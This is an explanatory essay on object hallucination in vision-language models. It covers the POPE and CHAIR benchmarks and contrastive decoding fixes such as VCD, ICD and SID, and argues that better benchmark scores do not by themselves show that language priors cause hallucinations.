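# Whether a successful hallucination fix shows that language priors were the cause

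## How vision-language models answer, and how their hallucinations are counted

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use such models to caption photographs, answer questions about them and read documents. The models sometimes mention objects that are not in the picture, an error researchers call object hallucination. A common explanation is that the language part of the model gives certain words a high probability in certain contexts, and that this overrides what the image shows. Several research groups have designed corrections based on this explanation, and these raise scores on hallucination benchmarks. What a higher score can show depends on how the models produce an answer and on what the benchmarks count.

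### From image to answer

Most of these models consist of an image encoder, a projection and a language model. LLaVA, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, joins them in a particularly simple way. Its encoder cuts the image into small square patches. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, gives 16 by 16 pixels as a typical size. The encoder turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), then passes the vectors through layers that combine information from different patches, so that each vector represents local detail and some of the wider scene.

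The projection then multiplies the encoder's output, Z, by a learned matrix W. The resulting vectors, H = W·Z, have the same length as the language model's word vectors and are called visual tokens. A token is the unit in which a language model handles text, usually a word or part of one. The language model receives the visual tokens together with the question's tokens and writes its answer one token at a time.

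Liu and colleagues started from a language model that had already learned from text which words tend to follow which. They first trained only the matrix, then trained it together with the language model on 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about images, keeping the encoder fixed throughout. LLaVA-1.5, the version that most later re-evaluations use, replaces the single matrix with a two-layer network and uses a higher-resolution encoder (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*). Newer models keep the same general design. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder, a two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token, and a language model. The model also feeds visual tokens from several encoder layers into several layers of the language model.

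At each step the language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(y) = exp(z_y) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

Here z_y is the logit of token y, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. On a yes/no question, nearly all the probability usually falls on the tokens "yes" and "no", and the answer then depends on a single number, z_yes − z_no. Raising that number by a fixed amount on every question makes the model say yes more often, whatever the images contain.

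### Greedy decoding and sampling

The token the model writes depends on both the probabilities and the decoding method. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5 whether there was a cell phone in an image that contained none. The model gave yes a probability of 8.8% and no a probability of 91.2%, a gap of about 2.3 between the two logits. With these same probabilities, greedy decoding always gives the correct answer, no, while sampling gives yes about 9 times in 100, and each yes counts as a hallucination.

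Sampling can also help, because a model that prefers the wrong answer will sometimes draw the right one, but it lowers accuracy overall if the model's preferred answers are right more than half the time. Suppose a model puts probability q on its preferred answer to every question, and that answer is right in a fraction a of cases. Greedy decoding scores a. Sampling scores aq + (1 − a)(1 − q), which is lower by (1 − q)(2a − 1). With a at 90% and q at 91.2%, greedy decoding scores 90% and sampling scores 83%, a difference of seven points with no change to the model.

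There is little reason to sample when a question has one correct answer. Sampling is more useful in open-ended writing, where people may want varied text. In a caption, though, each token the program draws becomes part of the input for the next one, so an unlikely object name stays in the text and can influence everything after it.

### Hallucinations and misses

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines object hallucination as generating content that is inconsistent with the objects in the image. The definition covers only whole objects, not wrong colors, numbers or positions. A model can also make the opposite error, called a miss, by denying an object that is there.

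Asserting an absent object and missing a present one both lower a model's accuracy, but they are separate failures. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) point out that captions are summaries, so readers don't expect them to list everything. They also cite research in which many visually impaired people cared more about correctness than coverage, though preferences varied. The language-prior explanation concerns why models assert absent objects. A method that only reduces misses may be worth having, but its success provides very little evidence for or against that explanation.

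Two rates distinguish the two kinds of error in a yes/no test. The hit rate is the share of questions about present objects that the model answers "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the share of questions about absent objects that it answers "yes". Every false alarm is a hallucination, and every "no" to a question about a present object is a miss.

### POPE

The most widely used yes/no test is POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, which Li and colleagues designed. Each question names one object, as in "Is there a chair in the image?" Each image has six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. A full run uses images from MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object, and from two visual question-answering datasets, A-OKVQA and GQA.

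The benchmark has three settings, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen:

- In the random setting, they come at random from all the objects not in the image.
- In the popular setting, they are the most frequent objects in the dataset that this image lacks.
- In the adversarial setting, they are the missing objects that most often appear alongside the ones present. A photograph of a laptop with no mouse might prompt a question about a mouse.

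Each source has 500 images and 3,000 questions per setting. The total is 27,000 questions, according to *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced one of the best-known fixes.

The settings get harder in that order. InstructBLIP, one of the models that Li and colleagues tested on MSCOCO, had a hit rate of 93 to 94% in all three, but its accuracy fell from 88.7% to 81.4% to 74.4%. Those figures imply false-alarm rates of about 16%, 31% and 45%, so the model answered "yes" about absent objects far more often when they were common or fitted the scene.

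A set of real counts makes the scores easier to follow. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, ran the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding on the 9,000 MSCOCO questions. Their figures give this table:

| | Model answers yes | Model answers no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object present | 3,453 hits | 1,047 misses | 4,500 |
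| Object absent | 257 false alarms | 4,243 correct rejections | 4,500 |

The hit rate is 76.7% and the false-alarm rate is 5.7%. POPE's usual scores come from the same four numbers, with yes as the positive answer:

| Score | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct answers of either kind, out of all questions | 85.5% |
| Precision | Hits, out of all yes answers | 93.1% |
| Recall | Hits, out of all present objects (the hit rate again) | 76.7% |
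| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 84.1% |
| Yes rate | Yes answers, out of all questions | 41.2% |

POPE's main score is F1, which ignores correct rejections and so favors yes answers. A model that answers yes to everything gets 50% accuracy without looking at the image, as *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) notes of a similar test, but its F1 is 66.7%. A model that answers no to everything has the same accuracy, but its F1 is zero by the usual convention because it has no true positives. Li and colleagues found that MultiModal-GPT answered yes to every question in the popular and adversarial settings, and that the original LLaVA did so on more than 95% of questions in every setting. Liu and colleagues attributed LLaVA's tendency to answer yes to a shortage of short-answer questions in its training data.

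In the table of counts, misses outnumber hallucinations by about four to one, so most of the room for improvement is in the misses. Suppose a change made the model more likely to say yes, turning 200 misses into hits and 100 correct rejections into false alarms. Accuracy would rise from 85.5% to 86.6% and F1 from 84.1% to 85.9%, but hallucinations would also rise, from 257 to 357. If a published table included only accuracy and F1, the change would look like a successful fix.

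Signal detection theory offers a way to spot this. It separates how well a model tells the two kinds of question apart from how willing it is to say yes, and *GeoContext* (2026), a study of how models judge claims about where a photograph was taken, adopts it because raw accuracy mixes the two. With H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate and z for the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, the two measures are:

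d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a positive c means a tendency to answer no. The counts above give a d′ of 2.31 and a c of 0.42. After the imagined change, d′ is 2.29 and c is 0.26. The model would be less inclined to answer no, but no better at telling present objects from absent ones.

Models vary a good deal in whether they lean toward "yes" or "no", and by how much. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) reports adversarial results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a more recent model, that imply a miss rate of 22% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The same table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B a recall of 91.1% and a precision of 72.1%, which imply a false-alarm rate of about 35%, much higher than the 5.7% above. The harder setting probably explains some of the gap, and differences in prompt or decoding may explain more, so a yes rate describes a model under particular test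 conditions.

POPE also has two features that favor methods that produce more yes answers. The first is that the questions about present objects are identical in all three settings, as Neuhaus and Hein (2025) explain in *RePOPE*. So the 3,453 hits above are the same 1,151 hits counted three times, and a method that recovers one missed object gains three correct answers in the pooled score.

Faulty labels also distort the count. Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-label all 500 MSCOCO images. Among questions whose official answer was yes, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. In one image, the object labelled "broccoli" was parsley. Among questions whose official answer was no, only 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. A model that correctly says there is no broccoli is therefore counted as missing an object, and a method that pushes it towards yes improves its score by making it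 match the wrong label.

Correcting the labels has a large effect on the scores. Of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested, 12 had more misses than false alarms under the original labels, and only 6 did under the corrected ones. The model with the best average F1 dropped to tenth. *SpecLook* (2026), a paper on faster image-inspecting agents, reports 234 apparent errors that its system made on POPE after a single look at the image. The corrected labels turned 137 of them into right answers and removed 41 more as ambiguous.

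### CHAIR

Yes/no questions do not show what a model volunteers when someone asks it for a description. The standard measure for that is CHAIR, or Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, from Rohrbach and colleagues. It compares the objects a caption mentions with the objects in the image, and it comes in two forms:

- The sentence-level score is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object. (The original captions were single sentences. For longer output, researchers count whole captions.)
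- The object-level score is the number of hallucinated objects divided by the number of all objects mentioned.

One of their examples is a caption about a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench. The image has no bench, so one of the three objects in the caption is wrong, which gives an object-level score of 0.33 and a sentence-level score of 1. Lower is better on both.

A program matches words to the 80 MSCOCO categories using a list of synonyms. It counts "player" as a person, for example, and does not count "hot dog" as a dog. To decide what is in the image, it combines the outlines that annotators drew around objects with the captions that people wrote. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone made hallucination look more common than it was, because people leave things out of captions and use "table" more loosely than the official category "dining table".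 Invented objects outside the 80 categories, such as lamps, do not affect a model's score, a limit that Bendre and colleagues acknowledge in their own results.

CHAIR scores also depend on how much a model writes. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption", its captions grew by about 40%, and the share containing a hallucinated object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. The simplest way to improve a CHAIR score is therefore to write less. For example, the caption "a person" will usually score perfectly.

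For this reason, a CHAIR score needs to be read alongside recall, the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports recall to check that captions with fewer hallucinations do not also leave out real content. If the CHAIR score falls and recall holds steady, the model is leaving out false objects and keeping the true ones. If both fall, the model may simply be mentioning fewer objects.

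Leng and colleagues named language priors, the expectations a model learns from text, as one of two essential causes of object hallucination, along with statistical bias in the training data. They built a decoding method to counteract both and reported F1 gains of up to 7.4 points on POPE. Other groups have also proposed a cause, built a fix for it and reported better scores. When a method based on a theory of the cause improves these scores, does that confirm the theory?

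## What the language-prior explanation claims, and the decoding methods built on it

Whether a successful fix shows that language priors caused the hallucinations depends partly on what the theory claims, and researchers use the term "language prior" for several different things. They were already using it in early work on visual question answering, the task of answering questions about a picture. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) argued that patterns in language are easier to learn than visual information, so models end up ignoring the image. The researchers built a dataset that paired every question with two similar images that had different answers, and all the models they tested did significantly worse on it.

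*Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) defines a language prior as a model's reliance on statistical patterns in text. A model can learn these patterns from text-only training or from later training on images and questions. The definition covers at least four sources of error, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

### Four kinds of expectation

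A language model learns from text that bananas are usually yellow. When a vision-language model built on it is given a picture of a black banana, it may still answer "yellow". Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Large Visual Language Models*, tested for such learned associations by asking about the color, shape and number of everyday objects while giving the model no image, or an image of pure noise. The models still gave specific answers, which tended to be "white" for color, "round" for shape and "many" for number. These answers can't have come from a picture, but the test doesn't show which stage of training produced them.

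It is possible to put a number on an expectation of this kind. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, give a model a sentence with a missing word, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach." Without the image, the model might say "volleyball", but the image shows the women playing soccer. Their score compares the probabilities that the model gives the two words when it has only the text:

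prior score = P(text-only answer) / [P(text-only answer) + P(correct answer)]

If the model gave "volleyball" 60% and "soccer" 20%, the score would be 0.75.

Co-occurrence is a different source of error. Dining tables usually appear with chairs, so a model that sees a table may mention a chair that isn't there. Models learn these associations from captioned images and from questions about them. Li and colleagues checked which objects four early models hallucinated when captioning MSCOCO images. On average, between 42% and 55% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most frequent categories in the dataset. In images with a dining table, 56% to 66% were among the ten objects that most often accompany one. Ten is only an eighth of MSCOCO's 80 categories, so the errors were far from random. However, guessing a common object would also be a good strategy for a model that couldn't see the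 object clearly.

The expectation of a chair starts from a table in the image, unlike the expectation that bananas are yellow. If the table were too blurred to recognize, the model would have less reason to expect a chair. Leng and colleagues treat co-occurrence as a "statistical bias" and keep the term "language prior" for what the language model brings from its own training. Their method for countering both is visual contrastive decoding (VCD).

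A model can also lean towards one answer word whatever the question is about. Early datasets encouraged this. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), in the first version of a popular dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". When Zhang and colleagues asked a model whether the fox in the image was brown, without supplying a useful image, it gave "yes" a higher probability than "no", although the two should have been equal. A lean like this adds roughly the same amount to z_yes − z_no on every question, so it can affect how many objects a model hallucinates, but it can't explain why the model hallucinates a chair rather than a giraffe.

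Finally, the false information may be in the prompt. *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) points out that asking for the color of a bicycle assumes that there is a bicycle. In one of its examples, the image shows a scooter, and models that had trained on questions about objects that were always present described a bicycle anyway. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) explains that this test is harder than POPE in one respect, because the model has to notice the false assumption without being asked whether the object exists. Prompts can also mislead about numbers. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a prompt asks for a description of four waterlilies when the image shows three. Models often corrected the prompt when there were few objects, but accepted the wrong number more often as the count rose.

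### Failure to perceive

The main alternative to all of these is that the model made a mistake in recognizing what the image shows. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues named visual misclassification and over-reliance on language priors as the most likely causes of hallucination. One of their captions read "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork. A model that predicted objects from the image alone listed a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. A model that predicted the caption's last word from the preceding words ranked "fork" first, so this error seems to come from language priors. For another image, a captioning model misidentified a black and white animal as a cat, which looks more like a visual error.

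Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, built a benchmark, HalluScope, to separate perception, co-occurrence and misleading prompts. For each of about 3,000 images, they asked whether the image contained an object that was there, an unrelated object that was not, and an absent object that would fit the scene. They then asked about a detail of that last object as if it were present, as in "What is the color of the chair?" These are the percentages of correct responses, where a correct response to the false premise is to reject it:

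| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Plausible absent object | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

Khayatan and colleagues conclude that these models perceive images well enough, and that most of their hallucinations come from the prompt and from learned associations. But poor perception could also explain the results for plausible objects. In one baseball scene, the unrelated object was a statue and the plausible one was a baseball cap. Caps are small and easy to confuse with helmets, so a model with poor perception could fail on the cap and pass on the statue. The effect of the false premise is harder to explain that way, because the questions with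 and without it concern the same absent object in the same image. LLaVA-1.5 correctly denied the plausible object 55% of the time, but rejected the false premise only 6% of the time.

### The causal claim

According to the language-prior explanation, a model's expectations cause its errors. This is a stronger claim than that models have expectations or that their errors often match those expectations. For a single hallucination, it means that the model would not have produced the hallucination if the prior had been weaker and the visual evidence had been the same.

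A simple sum shows what this does and doesn't imply. Suppose the model names an object when e + p is above zero, where e is the visual evidence for the object and p is the prior in its favor. (Real networks mix the two in more complicated ways.) Here are three invented cases:

| | Evidence e | Prior p | Total | Total without the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench that isn't there | −1.5 | +2.0 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
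| Dog mistaken for a cat | +1.5 | +0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| Fork in a blurry picture | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.4 | −0.1 |

The prior caused the bench hallucination, because the model would not have mentioned a bench without it. The prior also made "cat" more likely, but it didn't cause that hallucination, because the model had misread the image and would have output "cat" anyway. Without the prior, the model would not have mentioned a fork either, but a sharper image might also have prevented that error. In a case like this, both the language-prior explanation and the perception explanation are correct.

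An error that matches the language prior does not prove that the prior caused it. Fang and colleagues count an answer as biased if the model gives the same wrong word with and without the image. In their beach example, the wrong word fits the text, but it also fits part of the image, where men are playing volleyball. The model may have confused these men with the other group in the picture.

To explain hallucination in general, the claim must also hold for a large share of cases. To test it directly, researchers would need to weaken the prior without changing the evidence. This is easy when the prior comes from the prompt, because they can ask a neutral question, but much harder when it is stored across billions of parameters. Contrastive decoding is attractive partly because it is meant to weaken the prior while the model is running, without retraining.

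### Visual contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding comes from text-only models. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes the original version, which compares a capable "expert" model with a weaker "amateur" and reduces the amateur's influence on the output. Vision-language versions usually run the same model twice and alter its input the second time, which should make it more prone to hallucinate. Some papers call this second pass the amateur, and *CONCOR* (2026), a benchmark of contrastive decoding methods, calls it the reference branch.

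VCD alters the image. It mixes the original image v with random noise ε:

v′ = √s · v + √(1 − s) · ε

Here s is the share of the original image that remains. It shrinks as the program adds more steps of noise, until the result is indistinguishable from noise. The reasoning is that a model given little visual information has to rely on its language prior and on the associations in its training data.

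VCD then writes the answer one token at a time:

1. It runs the model on the original image, the question and the answer so far, which gives each token y a normal logit, z(y).
2. It runs the model again with the noisy image and the same text, which gives each token an altered logit, z′(y).
3. It combines the two logits into a corrected one.
4. It removes every token that was too improbable in the normal pass.
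5. It draws one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the answer and starts again.

The corrected logit is

z_cd(y) = (1 + a) · z(y) − a · z′(y)

which is the same as z(y) + a · [z(y) − z′(y)]. The second term is the contrastive correction. It is positive for tokens whose score falls when the image becomes noisy, and negative for tokens whose score rises. The number a sets its strength. At a = 0 there is no correction, and Leng and colleagues use a = 1 by default.

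Consider a photograph of a dining table with a vase on it and no chairs. The model has written "a table with a", and its two leading candidates are "vase", with a logit of 3.0, and "chair", with a logit of 3.4. If these were the only options, it would say "chair" 60% of the time. The effect of VCD depends on what the noise does to the two scores. In these invented examples, a is 1:

| What happens in the altered pass | Altered logits (vase, chair) | Corrected logits (vase, chair) | Probability of "chair" |
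|---|---|---|---|
| "Vase" falls more | 1.0, 3.0 | 5.0, 3.8 | 23% |
| Both fall equally | 1.0, 1.4 | 5.0, 5.4 | 60% |
| "Chair" falls more | 2.5, 1.4 | 3.5, 5.4 | 87% |

All the corrected logits are higher than the normal ones, but only the difference between them matters. The correction changes that difference, in favor of "vase", by

a × (fall in "vase" − fall in "chair")

VCD therefore helps only if the real object's score falls more than the hallucinated object's score in the altered pass. To change the leading candidate, VCD must also overcome the original gap of 0.4. By the same arithmetic, VCD helps on a yes/no question about an absent object only if the altered pass favors "yes" more strongly than the normal pass does.

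In the simple sum e + p, suppose that noise removes all the visual evidence and leaves the prior unchanged. With a = 1, the corrected score is 2(e + p) − p, or 2e + p, so subtraction doubles the weight of the evidence but doesn't reduce the prior. For the missing bench, the score falls from +0.5 to −1.0, and the hallucination disappears. But with a prior of +4.0, the score would only fall from +2.5 to +1.0, and the model would still mention a bench. Subtraction would cancel the prior completely only if the noise doubled it as well as removing the evidence. Leng and colleagues argue that noise amplifies priors, though their method doesn't depend on any particular amount of amplification.

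### The plausibility constraint

Subtraction can also raise the scores of tokens that make no sense. If "giraffe" has a normal logit of −4.0 and an altered logit of −13.5, its corrected logit is 5.5, higher than the 5.0 for "vase" in the successful example. Leng and colleagues also point out that the altered pass still gets grammar and common sense mostly right, so penalizing every token it scores highly would penalize good tokens too.

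To prevent this, VCD keeps a token only if

p(y) ≥ b · max_w p(w)

where p is the probability in the normal pass and the maximum is the probability of the top token. Every other token gets a final probability of zero. At the default setting of b = 0.1, a token must be at least a tenth as probable as the top one. In terms of logits, it must be within about 2.3 of the top, since ln 10 ≈ 2.3. "Vase" is only 0.4 behind "chair", so it stays. "Giraffe" is 7.4 behind, and the constraint removes it. By cutting off the improbable tokens, the constraint also makes sampling more like greedy decoding, with or without a contrastive correction.

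As a side effect, the constraint prevents the default version of VCD from correcting confident mistakes on yes/no questions. If the model gives a hallucinated "yes" more than about 91% of the probability, "no" has less than a tenth as much, so the constraint removes "no". The model then answers "yes" regardless of the altered pass's output.

### Instruction contrastive decoding and self-introspective decoding

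Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) changes the prompt, not the image. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) put a misleading role before the instruction, such as "You are a confused object detector." They designed the method mainly for models like InstructBLIP. In these models, a module between the image encoder and the language model uses the instruction to decide which visual features to extract. The prefix is supposed to disrupt this selection, making the model less certain how the image and text fit together and more likely to fall back on familiar objects. In their main example, the picture shows a dog, and the altered instruction raises the scores of "person" and "fork".

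Wang and colleagues tested the prefixes before they tested the fix. On MSCOCO images, InstructBLIP hallucinated common objects more often with a discouraging prefix, as well as objects that usually accompany a dining table. Encouraging prefixes also increased hallucination, but by less. These were supposed to make the model more confident about matching image and text, so it's hard to see how added uncertainty could explain both results. Perhaps any unusual prefix disturbs the model.

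ICD's formula also differs from VCD's. In the original paper, the corrected logit is z(y) − λ · z′(y), with λ = 1 and the same plausibility threshold of 0.1. If the prefix had no effect, every corrected logit would be zero, and the model would choose at random among the tokens that passed the threshold. VCD's formula would leave the original logits unchanged in that case. Bendre and colleagues describe ICD with the (1 + a) formula, which makes it easier to compare with the other methods.

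*Self-Introspective Decoding* (SID; Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the image and prompt unchanged but removes most of the visual tokens partway through the altered pass. It selects them using attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the others. After the third layer of LLaVA-1.5's language model, SID ranks the visual tokens by how much attention they receive from the latest text token, averaged over the attention heads (the parallel units that compute attention). It keeps only the 10% with the least attention for the remaining layers. For InstructBLIP, the cut comes after the fifth layer. SID then applies the (1 + a) formula and the plausibility constraint.

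If someone asks LLaVA-1.5 about a cup, the visual tokens with the least attention mostly show the background. The altered pass therefore loses most of the direct information about the cup, but it keeps some of the scene and whatever the early layers extracted from the whole image. Huo and colleagues hoped that this would produce hallucinations related to the scene, rather than the aimless ones that heavy noise tends to produce. In their view, the ideal altered pass gives high scores to objects that usually accompany the real one and a low score to the real one. This agrees with the arithmetic for the vase and the chair.

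Huo and colleagues' criticism of VCD is less consistent with the formula. Adding noise to an image of a baseball raised the scores of "football" and "basketball" and lowered the score of "baseball". They present the lower score as a danger to the correct answer, but it would help, because the formula raises tokens whose scores fall under noise. A more serious problem is that noise may change many scores for irrelevant reasons, and subtraction carries those changes into the output. Huo and colleagues also found that the correct answer often still ranked first with noisy images and misleading instructions, especially on yes/no questions. In those cases, there is little hallucination to subtract.

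SID is faster than the other two because its altered pass handles far fewer visual tokens. Huo and colleagues measured how long LLaVA-1.5 took on POPE's adversarial questions, and found that it needed 494 seconds without a fix, 904 with VCD, 974 with ICD and 668 with SID. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* describes another variant, M3ID, which removes the image from the altered pass. HALC instead compares different crops of the image. Zhang and colleagues also remove the image, but keep VCD's formula and constraint. They found that in a simpler correction, for questions with a fixed set of answers, noise and blank images did not improve results consistently, and the effect varied with the type of question.

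### The evidence for VCD

Leng and colleagues gave some evidence for their explanation before testing the fix. They showed a model a black banana among other colorful fruit and gradually added noise to the image. As the noise increased, the probability of "black" fell and the model increasingly favored "yellow" and "green". On noisy versions of MSCOCO's validation images, models more often hallucinated frequent objects and three objects that commonly appear alongside dining tables. LLaVA-1.5's performance on POPE also got worse as the noise increased.

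These results are good evidence that the priors exist and that models rely on them when noise obscures the image. The banana is a single example about color, but the object data show a similar pattern. The results are much weaker evidence that priors cause hallucinations in clear images. A person asked to name the color of a black banana in the dark would sensibly say yellow, but would still say black with the light on. The causal claim is about what would happen if the prior changed and the visual evidence stayed the same, but adding noise changes the evidence and leaves the prior in place.

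Leng and colleagues' main results came from POPE, where they compared VCD with direct sampling from the model's unmodified probabilities. VCD also sampled its tokens, but only after applying the contrastive correction and the plausibility constraint, so the comparison changed two things at once. Averaged over five runs, scores improved with VCD for LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL in all three settings, with accuracy gains of up to 5.8 points.

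The F1 gain of 7.4 points was for Qwen-VL in the popular setting on GQA. The precision and recall that Leng and colleagues report also imply a false-alarm rate for each result. Here is that case beside two from the random setting on MSCOCO, with direct sampling first and VCD second:

| Model and questions | F1 | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL, GQA popular | 74.8 → 82.2 | 71.4% → 84.1% | 19.4% → 20.4% |
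| LLaVA-1.5, MSCOCO random | 81.3 → 87.2 | 72.8% → 83.3% | 6.2% → 7.8% |
| InstructBLIP, MSCOCO random | 80.4 → 83.7 | 79.2% → 79.3% | 17.8% → 10.3% |

InstructBLIP hallucinated much less with VCD. Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated slightly more, but their scores rose because they missed fewer real objects. Leng and colleagues attributed most of the improvement to recall in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL and to precision in InstructBLIP, and they took this as a sign that VCD brings out different strengths in different models.

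They also reported gains on other benchmarks. InstructBLIP's total score rose by 18% on the parts of MME, another yes/no benchmark, that test existence, number, position and color, although its position score fell slightly. For open-ended answers, they used LLaVA-Bench, which has 60 questions about 24 images, and had GPT-4V, a commercial vision-language model, grade the responses out of 10. The accuracy grade rose from 3.2 to 4.2 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 4.8 to 6.7 for Qwen-VL. The grades for detail also rose, so VCD didn't improve accuracy simply by making the models say less.

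Leng and colleagues read the POPE results as a sign that VCD is pivotal in counteracting statistical bias and language priors. In their abstract, they go further and state that VCD "effectively reduces the over-reliance on statistical bias and unimodal priors", the two causes they call essential. But they inferred this reduction from the better scores and didn't measure how much the models relied on either cause after the correction.

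## The argument from a successful fix to a cause

Leng and colleagues treat better scores as evidence about the cause, and so do Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *NoLan*. Their decoding method works like VCD but gives the altered pass only the text, without an image. After reporting higher POPE scores in every setting they tested, they write that this underscores the method's effectiveness, "emphasizing that object hallucinations are predominantly driven by language priors". The experiments they ran on the cause before building the fix count as separate evidence. But in the quoted sentence, they skip several steps between the scores and the cause.

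### The steps in full

1. The model's benchmark score rose when researchers applied the fix.
2. The higher score means that the model hallucinated less.
3. The contrastive correction caused the improvement, and not something else that changed along with it.
4. The correction worked by weakening the language prior.
5. Therefore, the language prior was causing the hallucinations.

Whether the score rose at all depends on the comparison. Ren and colleagues compared NoLan with direct sampling, while Yin and colleagues tested one of the same models with greedy decoding and no fix. These are the accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the MSCOCO part of POPE, using NoLan-Plus, the more elaborate of NoLan's two versions:

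| | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling, no fix | 83.3% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| NoLan-Plus | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.8% |
| Greedy decoding, no fix | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% |

NoLan-Plus gained four or five points over sampling and almost nothing over greedy decoding. The two groups may have used slightly different set-ups, so the close match could be partly luck. With the 13-billion-parameter version, NoLan-Plus beat greedy decoding by 0.6 to 2.0 points. Part of the gain over sampling is arithmetic. If the text-only pass gives "yes" and "no" equal logits, a correction of strength 1 just doubles the gap between their logits in the pass with the image. In the cell phone example, that would cut the chance of a wrong "yes" from 8.8% to 0.9%, so sampling would behave almost like greedy decoding.

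VCD's results are also mixed against a greedy decoding baseline. When *ASCD* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2026) reran VCD against this baseline, average accuracy on POPE fell from 85.4% to 84.3% for LLaVA-1.5 and rose from 83.9% to 84.9% for LLaVA-NeXT, a later model.

Even a real rise in accuracy may come from fewer misses rather than fewer hallucinations. In one POPE comparison in *CONCOR*, SID raised accuracy from 83.1% to 84.7%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 8.1% to 8.9%. AvisC, a related method that uses attention to alter the visual information, had a slightly lower accuracy of 84.5% but cut the false-alarm rate to 7.0%. Step 2 therefore holds for AvisC but not for SID, despite SID's higher accuracy.

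The improvement may also have come from the plausibility constraint rather than the contrastive correction. When Yin and colleagues applied only the constraint to LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial GQA questions, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 76.3%, compared with 76.4% for the whole of VCD.

Step 4 concerns what the correction does to individual tokens. *CONCOR* includes a multiple-choice test in which real and absent objects compete as answers. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, VCD's correction favored the real object on only 41.6% of the questions, while AvisC's did on 98.3%. On POPE, Bendre and colleagues found that VCD's correction pushed 96.5% of the same model's hallucinated "yes" answers further towards "yes". These results count heavily against step 4 for VCD, and much less for AvisC. However, a correction could favor real objects without weakening any prior.

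### Why success alone proves little

The argument is that if language priors cause hallucinations, the fix will raise the score, and the score rose, so language priors were the cause. Logicians call this affirming the consequent, and it is invalid because the score could have risen for another reason.

A successful fix can seem to confirm even an absurd theory. Suppose someone believed that models hallucinate because nobody encourages them enough. They would predict that an encouraging prompt raises the score. When Yin and colleagues added "Answer Yes if possible" to POPE's questions, LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy in the random MSCOCO setting rose from 86.7% to 90.2%, higher than the 89.2% it reached with VCD. But the prompt only made the model more willing to say that objects were present, which does not correct a tendency to say so too often.

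The reverse argument, from a failed fix to a false theory, is valid if the theory guarantees that the fix will succeed. But the language-prior explanation doesn't guarantee that VCD will succeed. The noise must also bring out the prior without disturbing much else, the correction must be strong enough, and the plausibility constraint must not remove the right answer first. If VCD fails, any of these assumptions could be wrong. Neither a failed fix nor a successful one is therefore conclusive.

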